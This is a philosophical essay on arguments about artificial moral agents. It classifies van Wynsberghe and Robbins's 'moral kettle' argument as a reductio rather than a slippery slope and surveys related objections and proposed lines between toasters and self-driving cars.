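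Two of the other requirements, a grey area and a catastrophe at the bottom of the slope, fit no better than the table suggests. The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents is blurred, but van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't rely on this, and it wouldn't trap anyone in the way that addiction traps Alice. They also mention some serious harms, including stalking and blackmail, but people already suffer these when their data is misused. These harms are part of the supposed reason for giving appliances moral reasoning, not a result of doing so.

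The text counts against reading the appliance passage as a slope argument with its intermediate steps left out. Walton points out that many slope arguments are "compressed", with only the first step and the final outcome stated, but he also warns that filling in premises without evidence from the text risks attacking a straw man. The appliance passage belongs to a discussion in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins deny that machines will inevitably take on moral roles. It would be odd for them to predict there that moral robots will bring about moral kettles.

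### Why the appliance argument is a reductio

The wording of the passage also favours reading the argument as a reductio. As van Wynsberghe and Robbins move from industrial robots to household devices, they write that Scheutz's position "would imply" one result, that one "must concede" the next, and that the position "leads to the conclusion" they call untenable. These phrases describe what anyone who accepts Scheutz's view must also accept. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins don't predict that any company will make a moral kettle or describe what would cause one to, and their argument would be just as strong if everyone knew that no one would ever make one.

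LaFollette's account of consistency arguments, which he distinguishes from slippery slopes, fits the passage closely. In his schema we are told to do x for reason R, but R would also justify y, and y is immoral, so R does not justify x. With "untenable" in place of "immoral", the appliance argument becomes:

1. We should give care robots moral reasoning because they can harm people.
2. That reason would also justify giving kettles moral reasoning.
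3. Moral reasoning in kettles is untenable.
4. So the fact that care robots can harm people does not justify giving them moral reasoning.

Like the colleague's reply about the swimming lake, this argument removes a reason without settling the question. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins do call for a moratorium on selling supposedly moral robots, but their reason is not that moral kettles would follow.

The appliance argument is therefore best classified as a reductio. Its target is the principle that any autonomous machine that can harm people should have moral reasoning, and its purpose is to show that one of the usual reasons for AMAs proves too much. (Whether the principle really covers the kettle, which is not autonomous, is a question about the truth of a premise and doesn't affect the classification.)

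Calling the argument a slippery slope is still understandable. Alfred Sidgwick, whom Walton credits with the earliest textbook definition he knows of, described the "thin edge of the wedge" in 1910 as the objection that taking one step would leave us "logically bound to do something else which is plainly absurd or wrong". Jefferson's no-principled-distinction argument is similar, although she reports a debate about whether such arguments are slippery slopes at all. Kasenberg describes the slope as leading to "the logical conclusion" of Scheutz's position, so he probably means a logical slope, in which case his two names for the argument are compatible. But "logical slope" suggests an objection to the first step, whereas in the appliance passage van Wynsberghe and Robbins object to a principle. Someone could reject that principle and still build a moral care robot for some other reason.

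Walton notes that slope arguments also cause confusion because their form is comparable to that of a reductio. Someone making a slope argument reasons that if we take the first step, a catastrophe will follow, and that we should avoid the catastrophe and so should not take the step. The resemblance is only partial, because the second premise of a reductio is that the consequence is false, whereas the second premise of a slope argument is that the consequence would be bad, which does not mean it won't happen.

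The closest rival classification is a slope of precedent. Walton's example is the United States Supreme Court's 1989 decision in favour of Gregory Lee Johnson, who had burned an American flag at a demonstration. Justice William Brennan asked whether a government that could forbid burning the American flag could also forbid burning state flags, or copies of the presidential seal or the Constitution. His list resembles the one of household devices. But Brennan worried about later decisions, in which judges would have to choose which symbols were special enough to protect and would end up imposing their own political preferences. The appliances raise no such problem of selection, because if the principle applies to them at all, it applies to all of them at once.

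Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects to using Walton's scheme as a test, arguing that it was written to fit the drug example. In a logical slope, control has gone "from the very first step", so there is no later grey zone in which to lose it. If Hinton is right, every logical slope fails Walton's requirements about control, so the appliance argument can fail them and still be a slope.

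Hinton's definition has three premises: accepting a proposal would break a principle that people have accepted until now, they need that principle to argue against later proposals, and the last of those proposals is clearly undesirable. He allows a variant in which the first step establishes a new principle instead of breaking an old one. The appliance argument can be rewritten to fit this variant: if we build a moral care robot, we establish that any machine that can do harm needs moral reasoning, and we then have no argument against the moral kettle. This version is weaker than the original because a hospital might want a care robot to reason morally for a different reason, that it has to decide what to do when a patient refuses medicine, which doesn't commit anyone to building moral kettles. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins find the principle in Scheutz's work and criticise it there. They don't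 claim that building one robot would establish it, so their argument as it stands is not a slippery slope even on Hinton's definition.

### How to answer each kind

One way to answer a reductio is to deny the implication, which here means finding a relevant difference between the care robot and the kettle, so that the reason for giving the robot moral reasoning does not apply to the kettle. The other is to accept the result and argue that kettles capable of moral reasoning would be fine. Jefferson points out that if two cases really are alike, we can conclude either that both are wrong or that both are permissible. Some defenders of drugs that enhance thinking draw the second conclusion. They say we already try to improve children's minds with better teaching and smaller classes, so there is no good reason to forbid methods that act directly on the brain.

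Accepting the result can look desperate at first and reasonable later. LaFollette recalls Thomas Taylor's *Vindication of the Rights of Brutes* (1792), a parody of Mary Wollstonecraft's *Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Taylor argued that if women had rights then animals would too, which he expected his readers to find ludicrous, and most of them probably did. As LaFollette observes, few people today find animal rights ludicrous, even if they think the idea is mistaken, so the parody no longer works as an argument against Wollstonecraft. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins likewise depend on their readers finding moral appliances untenable. A reader who doesn't has no reason to accept their conclusion.

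A causal slippery-slope argument needs evidence about what will happen. When Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people in February 2015, opponents called it the first step towards designer babies. *The Economist*, which Walton quotes, replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. That is a fair reply to a prediction made without evidence, but a similar reply would not refute van Wynsberghe and Robbins's appliance argument. Manufacturers could build a moral care robot and then stop, and no shop sells moral kettles, but neither fact counts against the argument.

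The opposite mistake is to think that drawing a distinction refutes a prediction. Suppose a critic predicted that moral robots would lead to moral appliances. A philosopher could identify a real difference between a robot and a kettle, and the prediction might still come true because manufacturers and customers ignored the difference. LaFollette makes this point about logical slopes in general, that people may slide from one case to another even when the two are logically distinct. Judging whether they will do so requires evidence, such as the legal scholar Eugene Volokh's catalogue of the mechanisms involved and psychologists' experiments on how people classify similar cases.

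A causal version would also have a problem that the reductio avoids. Jefferson discusses Thomas Douglas's argument that if future generations will come to accept something, their acceptance is some evidence that it is acceptable. A critic who predicted that people would get used to moral kettles and see nothing wrong with them would have to explain why those people, who would have lived with moral kettles, would be worse judges of them than we are. There may be a good explanation, for instance that the manufacturers had misled them.

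Someone could also turn the appliance argument into a sorites by removing a driverless car's capacities one small step at a time until only a kettle is left, and claiming that no single removal could make the difference between needing moral reasoning and not needing it. Jefferson reports widespread agreement that arguments like this are invalid. Strictly speaking, the conclusion does follow from the premises, and the usual diagnosis is that the premise about single steps is false, even though nobody can say exactly where it fails. A blurred boundary can still separate clear cases. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles an hour might save as many lives as one of 30, so the exact figure is somewhat arbitrary, but driving at 90 past a school is clearly too fast. Similarly, an engineer who can't say precisely which machines need moral reasoning can still be confident that a kettle doesn't.

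### Whether slope arguments are fallacious

Calling an argument a slippery slope is often an accusation. Walton searched Google's collection of digitised books for the phrase "slippery slope fallacy" and found no uses in 1960, a slight rise by 1980, and a tenfold increase that peaked in the 1990s. Textbooks generally list slippery slopes as fallacies, though they sometimes add that a few are good arguments. Someone who calls the appliance argument a slippery slope may therefore seem to have refuted it without examining any of its premises.

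LaFollette advises against using causal slope arguments in moral and political debate, even though he accepts that some are sound. He thinks that they are especially likely to be vague, that they sway people too easily, and that another argument can always make the same point, usually better. His main argument is a dilemma. If we have good evidence that x leads to y, we should present it, as we would if someone proposed a speed limit of 90 miles an hour on interstate highways. If we lack such evidence, the image of the slope only plays on people's fears. He also objects that slope arguments favour the status quo, and notes that defenders of slavery and segregation used them.

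The dilemma is less damaging than it looks. Someone who presents good evidence that one small step will lead to another, and eventually to disaster, is still making a slope argument, and a good one. Bob's advice to Alice is still a slope argument when he adds statistics on addiction. LaFollette's historical examples show that people have used slope arguments to defend terrible things, but the same is true of most kinds of argument. He anticipates this reply and says that slope arguments are more persuasive than other bad arguments, which may be true but is itself an empirical claim.

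Telling people to avoid slope arguments altogether, because using good ones will lead to using bad ones, is itself a causal slope argument and needs the same kind of evidence as any other. David Enoch titled a 2001 article "Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments, You're on a Very Slippery Slope". It is more sensible to judge each argument separately, as Jefferson recommends. The slogan "Today trans fats, tomorrow hot dogs", for example, is more plausible where campaigners are already pressing for further bans on unhealthy food than where nobody is. Jefferson adds that many slope arguments would be more useful if people presented them as worries, drawing attention to a risk without claiming to have established it.

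None of this counts against van Wynsberghe and Robbins. LaFollette limits his advice to causal slopes, and he thinks the way to challenge a consistency argument is to show that the two cases are relevantly different. The appliance argument could still be bad, but not for the reasons LaFollette gives.

Hinton deals with the dispute by reserving the term for logical slopes that meet his definition, since he considers a so-called causal slope only an argument from bad consequences "with greater story-telling". LaFollette concentrates on causal slopes and excludes consistency arguments, so the two philosophers could use the same term for almost entirely different arguments. Hinton also gives three questions for testing a slope: whether the first step breaks the principle, whether we need the principle to resist the later steps, and whether the last step is undesirable. He applies them to the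 claim that same-sex marriage leads to incestuous or inter-species marriage. The claim fails on the second question because the objections to those marriages never depended on the rule that a marriage joins a man and a woman. His questions are more useful than a general charge of fallacy because they show which premise is wrong.

Stancu (2024), in *Where Do Slippery Slopes Live*, tries to explain when a slope argument is a fallacy and why people find it convincing anyway. To identify the fallacy, he uses pragma-dialectics, Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst's theory of argument as an exchange aimed at resolving a disagreement. The theory has ten rules, and breaking any of them is a fallacy. Stancu places the slippery slope under the rule that argument schemes must be used correctly, which a speaker breaks by predicting a bad outcome without giving any reason to expect it. Stancu therefore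 counts the bare claim that legalising cannabis will increase cocaine or heroin use as a fallacy. Walton would more likely treat it as an argument with steps left out and ask the speaker to supply them.

To explain persuasion, Stancu turns to Bayesian accounts of argument, in which a listener's degree of belief in a conclusion C, given evidence E, is

P(C|E) = P(E|C) × P(C) / P(E)

If two listeners hear the same evidence and agree about how well it fits the conclusion, the one who already thought the conclusion more likely, with a higher P(C), will end up more convinced. Stancu prefers a "soft" version of the theory, which starts from how people reason and requires only that their reasoning be broadly compatible with these principles.

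Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make no prediction about moral appliances, so they don't commit the slippery slope fallacy in Stancu's sense. But they drop Scheutz's restriction to autonomous machines, which may break a different pragma-dialectical rule, the one against attacking a standpoint that the other side has not put forward. If it does, the fallacy is a straw man.

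## Other slope and reductio arguments about moral machines

In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from an autonomous mobile gun when nobody expects it from a dishwasher or a cash machine. Shooting is more dangerous than cleaning, she writes, but that doesn't make a gun any more of a moral agent than a sponge. Bryson reasons from the appliance to the robot. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's kettle argument, made eight years later, goes in the opposite direction. Both arguments assume that the robot and the appliance are alike in the respect that matters.

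Several other arguments about moral machines derive something absurd or wicked from a definition or proposal as grounds for rejecting it. Their targets differ from that of the appliance argument, and some are weaker.

### The thermostat objection

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted a concept of moral agent that does not require free will, mental states or responsibility. They define agents relative to a "level of abstraction", which is roughly the set of features that an observer chooses to record. At a given level a system has a state s and a transition rule δ, which fixes its next state from the present one and any input x:

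s′ = δ(s, x)

The system is an agent at that level if it meets three criteria:

- interactivity: the system and its surroundings act on each other
- autonomy: it can change its state without any input
- adaptability: its experience can change the rule δ

A plain thermostat set to 20 degrees turns the heater on when the room is colder than that and off when it is warmer. It is interactive, but it changes state only when the temperature does, so it is not autonomous and does not meet all the criteria. In *The Ethics of Information*, Floridi (2013) reaches the same verdict in a table of things that a video camera might record for 30 seconds. A rock meets none of the criteria, a pendulum only autonomy, a postbox only interactivity, and a human being all three. Floridi counts a thermostat as adaptable in the table but describes a hospital thermostat as not adaptive a few pages later, though he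 treats neither as autonomous.

A learning thermostat, however, meets all three criteria for agency. Floridi says that a "futuristic" thermostat with autonomy, able to regulate its own criteria for operation, would be an agent, and his footnote cites a 2011 newspaper article about the Nest, a thermostat already on sale. Suppose a woman turns up the dial at six every morning for a fortnight, and on the fifteenth day the heating comes on at six by itself. Nobody touched the dial and the room was no colder, so the device changed state without input. Her habits have also changed its rule for when to heat.

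Whether the thermostat still counts as an agent under closer inspection depends on the level of abstraction. Floridi explains this with MENACE, a collection of matchboxes, described by Donald Michie in 1961, that learns to play noughts and crosses. Each of the 304 boxes stands for a position on the board, and the coloured beads inside stand for possible moves. The operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random. After a loss he removes the bead for each move played, after a draw he duplicates it, and after a win he quadruplicates it. The learning isn't visible in a single game, but someone who watches a long tournament sees the way of choosing moves change, and at that level MENACE is an agent. Anyone who can look inside the boxes and read the instructions finds a fixed procedure for moving beads, and at that level MENACE is not adaptable. Similarly, the thermostat is an agent to its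 owner but not to the engineer who reads its code.

Floridi counts an agent as a moral agent if it can also act in a way that can cause moral good or evil. Our thermostat seems to meet this condition. Suppose it learns during a warm spell that its ninety-year-old owner likes a cool bedroom. If it keeps the room cool when the weather turns cold, she may fall ill. Floridi and Sanders also suggest that an agent is morally good if all its actions respect some threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were a bedroom temperature of 16 degrees, a thermostat that let the room fall to 14 even once would be evil.

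The objection is therefore a reductio:

1. Any interactive, autonomous and adaptable system that can do good or evil is a moral agent.
2. A learning thermostat is such a system.
3. A learning thermostat is not a moral agent.
4. So premise 1 is false.

Floridi anticipates arguments of this form and replies that they work only if the result really is untenable. He considers four things an artificial agent might lack: goals, intentions, freedom and responsibility. He thinks a lack of goals is no obstacle because engineers can add goal-directed behaviour. He argues that intentions should not decide who counts as an agent, because observers cannot inspect anyone's intentions directly. He regards artificial agents as free in the sense that they could have acted differently. He concedes that they lack responsibility, since nobody sensibly blames a phone app, but he separates responsibility from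 accountability. The parents of a serial killer in his thirties may bear some responsibility for how he turned out, but the court holds only him accountable. In the same way, the thermostat would be accountable for the cold bedroom, while its engineers would be responsible for its design.

This reply keeps the definition consistent, but "moral agent" now means little more than a source of good or harm that learns. The thermostat doesn't represent its owner's health as a reason to heat the room, so it is at most an implicit ethical agent on Moor's scale. Formosa and Ryan exclude the thermostat, however well it learns, because they also require an AMA to make ethical judgments. Brey (2014) would instead call artefacts "moral factors" in the situations where people use them. Either change answers the objection by giving up premise 1.

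A different response keeps the three criteria but insists on the engineer's level of abstraction. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply, uses Floridi and Sanders's levels to bring out differences between computers and human moral agents, and considers whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility. Floridi has a counter-reductio against the claim that a machine cannot be a moral agent if its behaviour is traceable to its designer at some level. He argues that neuroscience may one day explain human behaviour just as completely, and then there would be no moral agents at all. The case against treating thermostats as moral agents is therefore better based on their lack of moral judgment than on their being explicable.

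### Tonkens on Kantian machines

In 2009 the philosopher Ryan Tonkens argued that an ethical framework for a machine must permit people to build that machine, and that Kant's ethics fails this test. Kant holds that rational, autonomous beings have a special dignity and that nobody may treat them merely as a means to an end.

1. A genuine Kantian moral agent is rational and free.
2. It is wrong to treat such a being merely as a means.
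3. Engineers would build Kantian machines merely as a means, to do work for people.
4. So building a Kantian machine violates Kantian ethics.

Another argument is that a Kantian machine that applied its principles consistently would have to condemn its own manufacture. Unlike the appliance argument, it doesn't depend on readers finding anything silly. The supposed conflict is between two parts of the same project, so even someone with no intuitions about robots can see it.

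But premise 1 describes a full ethical agent, and hardly anyone in machine ethics is trying to build one. Formosa and Ryan cite a proposal by Thomas Powers for a machine that applies Kant's universal-law test. A program could run that test without being free, much as accounting software can apply the tax code without being a taxpayer. If it isn't free, it has no Kantian dignity for its builders to violate. Tonkens could answer that such a program isn't a real Kantian agent, because Kant cares about acting from duty and a program only produces the acts that duty requires. He may well be right, but then his argument shows only that engineers should not build Kantian persons, and they may still build machines that use Kant's test.

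Even for a full ethical agent, premise 3 needs support. Parents often have children partly for their own reasons, such as wanting company in old age, without treating them merely as means. Formosa and Ryan say that the wrongness of enslaving babies is a reason to treat them well, but not by itself a reason against having them, and they think the same holds for conscious machines. The comparison is imperfect because engineers, unlike parents, can choose what their creation wants, and a machine designed to enjoy its servitude might be more troubling than an unwilling one.

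The wrongness of making something also doesn't determine the status of what is made. A woman whose father paid her school fees with stolen money can sincerely condemn theft, including his. Likewise, a Kantian machine could disapprove of its own creation and still apply Kant's principles correctly. Tonkens's test would then count against the machine's builders without making the machine incoherent.

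Tonkens's argument is narrower than the appliance argument. A utilitarian machine passes his test if building it does more good than harm, and he concluded only that machine ethicists should look for a moral theory other than Kant's.

### The servitude argument

The word "robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, meaning drudgery or servitude, and people want robots largely because robots will do what they are told. Formosa and Ryan discuss a worry, which they trace to a later paper by Tonkens, that moral agency would put an end to this. In its widest form the argument runs:

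1. Every robot that works in a morally salient context should be an AMA.
2. Most useful robots work in such contexts.
3. It is wrong to keep a moral agent as a slave.
4. So people must either stop using most robots as tools or wrong them.

Premise 1 is close to the principle behind the moral kettle. If premise 1 also covered appliances, and premise 3 were true of every AMA, nobody could use a kettle in good conscience.

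Bryson seems to turn the servitude argument into advice. By "slaves" she means "servants you own", and she thinks servants are good provided no person is dehumanised. In her view, robots are not persons, and engineers should keep it that way. She argues that builders have a duty to make robots to which owners have no obligations. They should back up a robot's memories elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that nobody in a burning building hesitates over whether to save a robot or a human being. They also need not make it suffer, since a program can detect and report rough treatment without suffering.

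She also worries that people who mistake robots for persons may give machines the time and affection they would otherwise give one another, and that institutions may use machines to avoid their duties. Her example of the second danger is an unstaffed railway station. When a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or order a taxi to the airport.

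Bryson's case against calling robots moral agents relies partly on her description of a machine with moral agency as one to which we would owe the obligations that we owe to a person. Machine ethicists need not accept this description, because being able to weigh moral considerations is different from being owed consideration. A newborn baby, for example, is owed a great deal but cannot weigh moral considerations. A machine that can weigh them but is owed nothing is less familiar, though the chess program is a fair precedent, since it performs a task that goes along with a mental life in humans. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, in the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, say that their ethical machines would lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They welcome this, because they want the blame for a machine's misconduct to fall on its designers and builders. They therefore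 agree with Bryson about responsibility, even though they build the kind of machine she objects to.

Formosa and Ryan answer the servitude argument by denying that all robots need to be AMAs. A robot vacuum cleaner doesn't need advanced moral capacities, so people can keep using it as they please. This reply needs a reason for excluding the vacuum cleaner, and a supporter of the appliance argument would challenge that exclusion. Their second reply is more useful because it would work even if every robot were an AMA. The car that counts pedestrians before it swerves, for instance, has moral powers too limited to give it important moral status, and the same would be true of a kettle with a few rules against scalding people.

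More advanced machines are harder cases. On a common view, a general-purpose AMA without consciousness would have no right not to be enslaved. Formosa and Ryan nevertheless think that abusing one might be indirectly wrong, especially if it looked human, because it could encourage people to treat each other badly. Kant similarly said that a man who has his old dog shot wrongs no one but damages his own humanity. A conscious machine with free will would deserve rights like ours. Formosa and Ryan suggest that even if its makers knew others would enslave it, existing in an unjust world might be better for it than not existing. This is their weakest point, because it would also seem to excuse a couple who had a child knowing that a slave trader would take it, as long as the child's life was worth living.

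The philosopher Petersen thinks that people could create robots with full ethical significance, but he distances himself from the view that giving them menial work would be "a new form of slavery". Someone can therefore reject the servitude argument without denying that artificial persons are possible.

### From moral agency to rights

Another worry is that if machines reason about right and wrong, they will acquire moral standing, then legal rights, and eventually citizenship. The argument has a logical version and a causal one.

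The logical version starts from the common assumption in ethics that every moral agent is also a moral patient. Floridi distinguishes moral agents, who can do right or wrong, from moral patients, to whom others can do right or wrong. On the view he calls standard, the two classes are identical. Environmental ethicists usually add patients that are not agents, such as animals. On both views, an AMA would therefore be a patient too. Floridi finds only supernatural candidates for an agent that is not a patient, such as Aristotle's God, who affects the world but cannot be affected by it.

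An explicit ethical agent without consciousness may be a more ordinary candidate. It acts on moral considerations, but arguably nothing can go well or badly for it. If so, the first step of the slope fails, because the traditional views were about agents that were conscious as well as moral. Floridi would still count the machine as a patient, since he gives minimal moral value to every entity, including stones and data files. But he adds that other concerns can override that value and that it would be silly to call smashing a stone a moral crime, so being a patient in this minimal sense doesn't lead to rights.

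The later steps are no more secure. Formosa and Ryan report the common view that moral rights require consciousness, intentionality and free will, which an explicit agent lacks. Legal rights have never followed moral standing closely. Companies have legal rights although they feel nothing, and a tourist has full moral standing but no claim to citizenship of the country she is visiting. Alejandro Rosas does predict in the joint reply that AI will reach the status of a person, but he expects this to happen when AI reaches human-level intelligence across all domains, not to begin with a care robot that can weigh a patient's wishes.

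The causal version can still hold despite these distinctions, because people may ignore them. On this version, a machine that talks about duty and fairness will seem like a person, its owners will start to feel obligated to it, and legislators will eventually respond. The first step has some support. Formosa and Ryan cite research in which people treated even very basic social robots more as persons than as things. Kate Darling found that people hesitate to smash a robot after hearing a story that personalises it. Bryson recalls that in the mid-1990s educated colleagues told her, without prompting, that it would be unethical to unplug a humanoid robot she was working on, even though the robot did not function at all.

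That last detail counts against the prediction. If people extend moral concern to a robot that does nothing, moral reasoning can't be the trigger, and a ban on AMAs would not prevent that concern. A face, a name or a friendly voice may matter more. Citizenship doesn't depend on moral reasoning either. In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference that it had made a humanoid robot called Sophia a citizen, and nobody had first tested whether Sophia could reason about right and wrong.

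All these observations were made before people began having long daily conversations with chatbots, so they are a poor guide to attitudes in 2026. Chatbots are a better test because they can discuss moral problems at length without having a body. A useful study would compare people's attitudes to a system that gives moral reasons with those to an equally fluent and friendly one that doesn't. If only the first attracted support for rights, the prediction would be much more credible. A general rise in concern for AI systems would not be enough, since it might have another cause.

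The critic must also explain why the final outcome would be bad. Nyholm explains in *Social Robots and Society* that views differ on whether a robot's moral standing depends on its properties or on how people relate to it. If relationships count, growing human attachment is part of what gives a robot its standing, and the critic can't simply call that attachment a mistake. Someone who thinks only properties count can say that people would be giving rights to machines that can't benefit from them, perhaps to the detriment of people who can.

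### How the arguments compare

The table sorts the arguments by type and by whether they treat different levels of Moor's scale as one.

| Argument | Type | Levels treated as one | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat objection | Reductio of a definition | None, but it exposes a definition that lets implicit agents count as moral agents | Require the machine to make moral judgments |
| Tonkens on Kantian machines | Reductio of a project | Explicit and full | A machine can apply Kant's test without being a Kantian person |
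| Servitude argument | Reductio in the form of a dilemma | Explicit and full | A simple AMA has no status that would make using it wrong |
| Agency to rights, logical version | Logical slope | Explicit and full | Moral reasoning without consciousness does not bring rights |
| Agency to rights, causal version | Prediction | None, although it expects the public to do so | Ask whether moral reasoning is what causes the concern |

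The distinction between explicit and full ethical agents is thus the main reply to Tonkens, the servitude argument and the logical slope to rights. It doesn't answer the appliance argument, because van Wynsberghe and Robbins never suppose that a moral kettle would be conscious, free or entitled to anything. They find it untenable for a kettle even to reason about right and wrong.

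## Replies that draw a line between the toaster and the self-driving car

Formosa and Ryan accept the appliance argument's point that nobody should turn a toaster into an AMA. A toaster can burn someone, but one that works reliably and safely is good enough. They think some other machines should be AMAs, since rejecting the claim that all machines that can do harm should be AMAs doesn't establish that none should. This answers the appliance argument only if there is a good reason to treat a self-driving car differently from a toaster.

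### All, some or none

With H for "can harm people" and M for "should be an AMA", the positions are:

All: ∀x (Hx → Mx)

Some: ∃x (Hx ∧ Mx) and ∃x (Hx ∧ ¬Mx)

None: ∀x (Hx → ¬Mx)

A toaster can harm people but should not be an artificial moral agent (AMA), so not all machines that can harm people should be AMAs. The example doesn't help us decide whether some or none of them should be, because it is consistent with both.

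Formosa and Ryan attribute "none" to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, whose stated purpose of shifting the burden of proof doesn't require it. They need only show that the reasons machine ethicists have given so far are not good enough. A pharmacist can likewise say that nobody has shown a drug to work without claiming that it doesn't work. Their proposed moratorium on sales doesn't require "none" either, because a regulator can keep a drug off the shelves until there is evidence that it works.

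However, they also advise engineers to "simply not do it", on the grounds that moral reasoning seems to give robots no critical or unique function. That claim covers every robot, so a single kind of robot that needed moral reasoning to do something important would refute it. To support this advice, they do need to show that close to "none" of them need moral reasoning. The toaster example can't show that, so they have to rely on their other claim, that safe design and restricted use are enough.

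The logical point doesn't meet the burden of proof, because claiming that some machines should be AMAs doesn't identify which ones. Formosa and Ryan accept that they need to explain when AMAs are appropriate, and they describe their paper as groundwork for that explanation.

### Moral situations and moral roles

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a care home works among frail people it could hurt. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The same goes for a heart monitor in intensive care or a microwave on a hospital ward.

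Van Wynsberghe and Robbins's most detailed example is Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns of breathing and speech that indicate a heart attack. It passes its findings to the operator, who decides what to do and keeps all the responsibility, so Corti has no moral role even though lives depend on the call. They use this example against the claim that artificial moral agents are inevitable. They argue that people can decline to give a machine a moral role, and that a machine without one is like the hospital microwave and should be of little interest to machine ethicists.

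The distinction explains why the toaster's ability to burn someone isn't enough to justify giving it a moral role, but it doesn't tell us which machines should have one. The therapy dog isn't a decisive example either. In the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, Adam Poulsen says the residents would have a better time if a therapy dog could understand their values and act on them, though he admits the idea is outlandish. The only reason we don't ask dogs for moral reasoning may be that they can't do it.

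Fabio Fossa objects that Corti was never a candidate for being an AMA because it isn't autonomous. If an emergency service got rid of its operators and let Corti send ambulances by itself, Fossa thinks it would be an AMA and should work in a way the old operators would find morally satisfactory. Alejandro Rosas disagrees. He thinks Corti can't act alone because it isn't reliable enough about the facts. Once it could recognise a heart attack as well as a person can, he thinks it could send an ambulance with no more moral reasoning than a cash machine uses to hand over money.

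Which of them is right depends partly on whether there are enough ambulances. If one is always free, "send an ambulance to every heart attack" is a good rule. If two callers are dying and only one ambulance is free, someone has to decide who gets it, although the health service might have written a rule for that too.

### The task, the purpose and the domain

Fossa's general test is whether a task requires moral agency when a human does it. If it does, he argues, anyone who fully automates the task also gives the machine a moral role. A manufacturer could make the machine freeze whenever a moral question came up, but then it would not be autonomous and few people would want it. Driving requires moral agency by this test, and Fossa sees three options for self-driving cars: ban them, build them without moral sensitivity, or build them with it. He prefers the last, but his proposal is fairly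 modest. The car would be an autonomous tool that works within morally important constraints, not a responsible agent like a human driver.

Even so, the test is too broad, because some tasks require moral qualities in people but not in machines. A bank clerk has to be honest because she could steal the cash, while a cash machine has no motive to steal and only needs to count correctly. A night watchman who sees smoke has a duty to wake all the tenants, even those he dislikes, but a smoke alarm can wake them without having any duties. We would have to ask which moral part of the task remains when a machine does it.

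Erica Neely places machines on a spectrum from toasters and microwaves, which have very narrow purposes, to "true" AI, which has interests of its own and can evaluate moral situations. She argues that a general-purpose machine would probably need to be an artificial moral agent (AMA), because it would meet all sorts of situations and nobody could supervise every one. She says it is hard to know whether machines in the middle of the spectrum would need to be AMAs.

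Her discussion of the fourth glass of wine contains a more useful test, based on what the machine is for. An extendable grabber doesn't check whether it is reaching for a sock or a syringe of heroin, and its owner wouldn't want it to. A robot that serves as an extra pair of hands should likewise bring the wine. A robot that looks after someone's health probably should not, but it may have to consider that patients can refuse treatment, or that this patient is dying and would enjoy a drink. The health robot could well be better if it were an AMA.

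Neely's test works best when only the owner is affected. A self-driving car also extends its owner's abilities by taking him to work while he reads, but the pedestrians it passes have not agreed to serve his purposes.

Rosas draws the line by how many kinds of fact a machine has to deal with. In a limited domain, he says, designers can write rules of the form "if the facts are p, do x", and only the designers need to know the moral principles behind them. He thinks this is enough for current care robots, which can treat a patient's needs and requests as facts, though perhaps not for a robot that has to make a patient feel loved. In his view, only robots that can learn about any subject and move freely in the world will inevitably need moral reasoning.

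A limited domain can still be too big for a list of rules. If a decision depends on n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible situations, so ten facts give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Designers can group most of these together, but a program that groups situations by how much they threaten a patient's dignity has begun to represent a moral consideration. A machine can also have broad knowledge but a narrow range of actions. For example, a fridge with a general-purpose chatbot can talk about nearly anything, but the only other things it can do are keep food cold and order more.

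Poulsen would equip a machine with moral reasoning where doing so is "sensible". He thinks it is sensible when the machine can adapt to a person's values without causing physical or psychological harm by interfering with safety measures or its main job. His example is an electric wheelchair with sensors that stop it before it hits anything. An impatient user may take over the steering and choose the speed, and Poulsen counts letting her do so as an ethical decision. If she is about to hit someone, the chair locks her out of the controls. He would not make a car's breathalyser an artificial moral agent, because its main purpose is safety and it might have to choose between two options that could both cause harm.

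Giving safety priority works well for the wheelchair, but it can be a moral mistake. Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a robot that goes on feeding her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would consider its behavior wrong. Poulsen's safety-first rule also provides no way to choose when the safety of two people conflicts, such as when the wheelchair must either hit a pedestrian or brake so hard that it throws its user out.

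### Whether safe design is enough

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins would deal with dangerous machines, such as lift doors and lawn mowers, through safe design and limits on where people use them. Formosa and Ryan reply that designers need not choose between safety and moral agency, and that in three kinds of case a machine may need more than safe design.

- **Doing nothing allows harm.** A safe robot won't accidentally push you into a river, but it won't try to save you if you fall in.
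- **One person's safety conflicts with another's.** A car may have to hit several people or swerve into one, and a robotic triage nurse may not have enough medicine for everyone.
- **Safety conflicts with another value.** A robot that considers only safety might try to make a patient take her medicine after she has decided not to. The Andersons' robot EthEl, by contrast, weighs the possible harm against her autonomy.

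They add that even in these cases, a machine needs moral reasoning only if handing the judgment to a human is impossible, too slow, too inefficient, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate. In an emergency stop, for instance, there is no time to ask anyone. Ben Byford makes a similar point in the joint reply, and doubts that passengers in self-driving cars will stay alert enough to take over.

This condition rules out many gadgets, but it is loosely worded. A manufacturer could call it "inefficient" to interrupt a customer about almost anything. Speed alone can't settle when to leave a decision to the machine, because Formosa and Ryan think we may want a human to control autonomous weapons even though a machine would react faster. Someone has to decide when it is inappropriate to ask a person before building the machine, and that decision is itself a moral judgment.

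One objection is that engineers should make robots more capable instead of more ethical. In Alan Winfield's experiments, a guard robot tried to stop others from falling into a hole but couldn't save them all. Critics replied that a more capable robot would have helped more than a more ethical one. Formosa and Ryan accept that capability matters, and that safer cars will face fewer terrible choices because they can stop in time more often. But even a more capable robot couldn't treat two patients with a single dose of medicine.

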